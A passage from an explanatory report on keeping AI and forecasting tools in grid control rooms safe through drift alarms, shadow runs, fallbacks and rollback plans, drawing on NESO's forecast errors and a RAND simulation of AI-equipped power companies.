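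The error level treated as normal also has to vary with the seasons. NESO's five-year average error is 525 MW for July and 813 MW for March, so a year-round threshold of 760 MW would set off an alarm in an ordinary March and miss a serious decline in accuracy in July. Engineers could compare each month with the same month in earlier years, but a rolling average gradually rises as bad results enter it. The five-year average for March rose from 793 MW to 813 MW after the poor March of 2026. Fixing each month's baseline at the time of validation avoids this.

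### A retrained model is a new tool

Retraining can change a tool's behaviour even if nobody edits the code, as the New England voltage study showed. A retrained model or vendor update therefore needs its own version number, backtest and shadow run.

A new version of the tool can run in shadow mode beside the one in service, on the same live inputs. Similarly, NESO reports that its new dispatch optimiser, which is conventional software, is ready to run in parallel with the older algorithm that advises operators.

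Engineers should compare the average errors of the old and new versions and also study the cases where their outputs differ widely. Suppose the new version is 4% more accurate over 90 days (4,320 half-hours) but differs from the old one by more than 500 MW in 60 of those half-hours. An engineer can review those 60 cases in a day or two, and a serious new fault would probably be among them. The team should also keep a file of past failures and difficult cases, and reject any new version that fails a case the old one handled.

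The length of the shadow run can depend on the change. A month may be enough for routine retraining with the same inputs, if the new version also passes the replayed cases. A new type of model or a new source of weather data could behave differently in each season, so it needs closer to a year.

Software can retrain a model automatically, but a person should decide whether to deploy the new version. If a sensor was stuck for two weeks, the retrained model may have learned from the false readings. A model retrained on only the latest 12 months of data may also get worse at handling a kind of storm that last occurred three years ago.

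With a vendor's product, the contract should require notice of every update and let the company keep the old version until the shadow run ends. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. In July 2026 NESO listed upgrades enforced by Microsoft among the reasons for slow progress on its forecasting models. A vendor can also change a tool indirectly, through the data it supplies. NESO plans to use commercial forecasts in its demand forecasting, and if the supplier changes its method, NESO's inputs will change even though its own code stays the same.

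### How long to keep the old method running

The old method should stay in service at least until the new tool has worked through every season and operators have switched back to the old method under real conditions. After that, the company has to weigh the cost of keeping a second system, including licences, servers, security updates, data feeds and people who understand it.

Suppose keeping the old method costs £500,000 a year, and working without either system would add £200,000 a day in reserve costs. The old method pays for itself if the company needs it for at least two and a half days a year. If there is only an even chance that it will work when called on, the break-even point doubles to five days. The risk of a rare event that could cut off supply would justify keeping the old method for longer, but only if it would work during that event.

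An unmaintained fallback can fail even if nobody changes it. A data feed may change format, a security certificate may expire, or the only person who knows how to restart the program may retire. Lookup tables also go out of date, as Britain's seasonal reserve tables did between 2018 and 2021. In July 2026 the tools behind the British demand forecast had many technical problems, which NESO attributed largely to moving its IT services onto independent systems.

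The best way to keep the old method ready in case the new tool is withdrawn is to run it every day in shadow mode and score its results. Operators also test the old method in real use whenever they practise without the tool. If the company can't afford to keep the old method running, it should replace it with a simpler fallback that it can maintain. For a demand forecast, the fallback might be demand on the same day last week, corrected for temperature.

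Preparing a fallback can be worth a delay. NESO's control room exchanges data and dispatch instructions with power companies over a link that was due to move to its new balancing platform in early 2026. NESO reports that, after feedback from customers, it postponed the move by a quarter to add automatic switching between the main and backup routes. In the old system, people had to switch routes by hand.

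### Moving Britain's demand and solar forecasts

NESO has been moving its forecasts from older systems to a new cloud platform. It moved the wind forecast first, in November 2024, later than planned. NESO checked the wind model before release and reports a significant, lasting improvement. The average wind forecast error for the year to March 2025 was 4.4% of capacity, down from 5.7% the year before and below the benchmark of 4.7%.

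In early 2025 NESO ran validations to prepare three older products for the move: the national demand model, the demand forecasts for individual grid supply points (where local networks connect to the transmission grid), and the national solar forecast. NESO doesn't give the test periods, thresholds or results. It was also validating a new AI prototype for national demand and was about to start on new solar models.

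Meanwhile, the demand forecast in use had an average error of 646 MW for the year to March 2025, against a benchmark of 591 MW. NESO acknowledged that this was "below standard". The error was above the benchmark in 11 of the 12 months and more than 5% above it in eight, although NESO blamed a few poor months. It gave solar forecasting as the main cause. March 2025 was the sunniest March on record in England, and NESO's largest error that month was 4.9 GW. For one of the worst days, it also listed factors that its models had not identified.

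In February 2025 NESO gave Ofgem a plan to improve its demand and wind forecasts, setting out the problems and its intended solutions. That June, Ofgem's *Performance Panel's end-scheme report on NESO's performance over Business Plan 2* still found that NESO had met expectations overall for running the control centre in 2023–25. An overall rating can easily hide a weak forecast. Ofgem stopped judging NESO's demand forecasts against a fixed benchmark in April 2025, though NESO still publishes the errors each month.

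The results have since become worse:

| Period | Average error | Five-year average for the same months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 646 MW | About 622 MW | 4% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 682 MW | 628 MW | 9% |
| April to July 2026 | 805 MW | 608 MW | 32% |

(The benchmark for the first year was 95% of the five-year average, so 591 MW corresponds to about 622 MW.)

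The evidence doesn't support blaming the new platform. NESO was still preparing to move the demand forecast when it reported the first year's shortfall, and wind forecasts improved on the same platform. NESO closed the old forecasting system in April 2026, just before some very poor months, but does not connect the two. The largest monthly error came in March, before the closure.

In a separate migration, NESO has been moving its IT services from shared systems to its own. In May 2026 it said this had hampered work on the new demand models. By July it said the IT problems were also affecting the forecasts themselves, though solar remained the largest influence.

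The replacement models have been delayed. In May 2026 NESO described a new national demand model as delivered, but its metrics report from the same month listed approval for operational use as still expected in the second quarter. By July the date had slipped to the third quarter. NESO intends to combine two new demand models into one forecast, which should help when one model is wrong, but less when both receive the same wrong weather forecast. The new solar models do well under clear or fully overcast skies but still struggle with changing conditions.

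NESO's monthly figures also show how hard it is to choose an alarm threshold. Suppose engineers had kept a running total from April 2025, adding each month's error above the five-year average, minus an allowance of 50 MW. An alarm set at 200 MW would have sounded in October 2025. Errors then fell below average in December and January, so the alarm might have looked false. An alarm set at 300 MW would not have sounded until June 2026, when the average error was 922 MW. Anyone choosing these thresholds now already knows the results, so the example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show which alarm was better.

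### Tools that work alone and fail together

Monitoring one tool at a time can miss problems that arise between tools. The American research organisation RAND explored this by simulating a grid on which more and more companies adopt AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing model with two kinds of player: generators, and aggregators that buy power for groups of customers. Each tries to increase its own payoff, but all are penalised heavily if supply and demand don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen company can change how much power it produces or uses. It usually chooses the action with the highest payoff, but occasionally a worse one. Some companies also lose communications at random and can't change anything.

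Tapia and colleagues model "AI" as giving a company one of four advantages: it can consider more options, it gets more turns, it loses its connection half as often, or it picks the best option more reliably. Nothing in the model learns from data. They tested each advantage separately, with between one and 12 AI-equipped companies of each kind, and ran every case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

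Serious trouble arose only when companies with AI could consider any change, while those without it could consider only small changes to what they were already doing. With few AI companies, the combined payoff rose slowly and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but more runs then dropped to a much worse state and tended to stay there. An AI company would occasionally make a very large wrong move that the next companies to act couldn't make up for.

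When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI companies to small changes too, the collapses stopped and the combined score settled at about −970,000. The score was about −4.5 million in the collapsed state and about −15,000 with few AI companies and no restriction. In this model, limiting the tools prevented the worst result but left the score far below the best one.

The simulations provide very little evidence about when a real grid would get into trouble. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and it has no central body that can correct several companies at once, which is a system operator's main job. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, which had found the worse state but not the better one. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the fast and stable case had three or six AI companies of each kind, so it doesn't provide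 a safe number even for the model. RAND says in a summary for general readers that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model doesn't include this confusion, only companies that can't move far enough to compensate.

It points out that a test of one tool relies on assumptions about how everyone else will behave. A simpler example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a region has 100 MW too much power, and a tool tells batteries to absorb 80% of any surplus it measures, or to release enough power to cover 80% of any shortage. Now suppose two or three companies install the same tool and all respond to the same measurement at the same time.

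| Tools in use | Surplus at the start | After one run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 MW | 20 MW | 4 MW | 1 MW |
| Two | 100 MW | −60 MW | 36 MW | −22 MW |
| Three | 100 MW | −140 MW | 196 MW | −274 MW |

One tool settles the region quickly, but three together remove 240% of the surplus, so each correction causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Each tool would pass its own backtest, and running all three in shadow mode wouldn't reveal the problem either, because none of their actions would affect the measurement.

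System operators therefore need a list of the automatic tools that respond to each measurement, including those that other companies own. They should test these tools together in one simulator, and again when someone adds another. The tools could also act in turn, or share one correction between them. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, which would make the list much easier to compile. It also recommends sandboxes for testing AI before deployment.

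### Withdrawing the tool and bringing it back

The rollback plan should name the trigger and the person who decides, so that nobody has to argue about either during an incident. For the coupler tool in advisory mode, it might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation would breach a limit, or an operator doubts the tool for any reason | Operator on shift | Withdraw it at once |
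| The sensitive drift alarm sounds | Engineer who owns the model | Investigate within two working days |
| The strict drift alarm sounds | Control-room manager | Withdraw it the same day |
| A vendor reports a fault in the version in use | Control-room manager | Withdraw it until engineers know whether the fault matters |

A tool in automatic mode also needs the immediate fallback described earlier, which doesn't wait for a person.

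The company then has to choose what to go back to. If the trouble began with an update, the previous version of the tool is probably the best choice. If the grid or the data has changed, the previous version is likely to have the same problem, so operators should return to the method they used before the tool.

The steps are:

1. The operator switches the tool off and confirms that the fallback is running on current data.
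2. The operator checks that the grid is secure as it stands, including any coupler that is open because of the tool's advice.
3. The shift lists the tool's recommendations that have yet to take effect, such as a switching plan for tomorrow, and checks or cancels each one.
4. The shift tells everyone who uses the output, including neighbouring control rooms and the next shift.
5. Engineers save the inputs, logs and exact model version before anyone restarts or repairs anything.
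6. Engineers reproduce the fault on a copy of the system.

Before restarting the tool, the engineers should be able to explain the fault and show that the repaired version handles both the case that caused it and the file of earlier difficult cases. The repaired version then runs in shadow mode until it has encountered similar conditions again. If the fault appeared about once in 1,000 runs, then by the rule of three the engineers need around 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show that the rate has fallen. Someone outside the development team should approve the restart. The alarm thresholds should stay the same, since loosening them would make the same drift harder to see.

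If engineers can't find the cause of a failure, the tool can return to use only in conditions clearly different from those in which it failed. If nobody can say what the failure conditions were, it should stay off.
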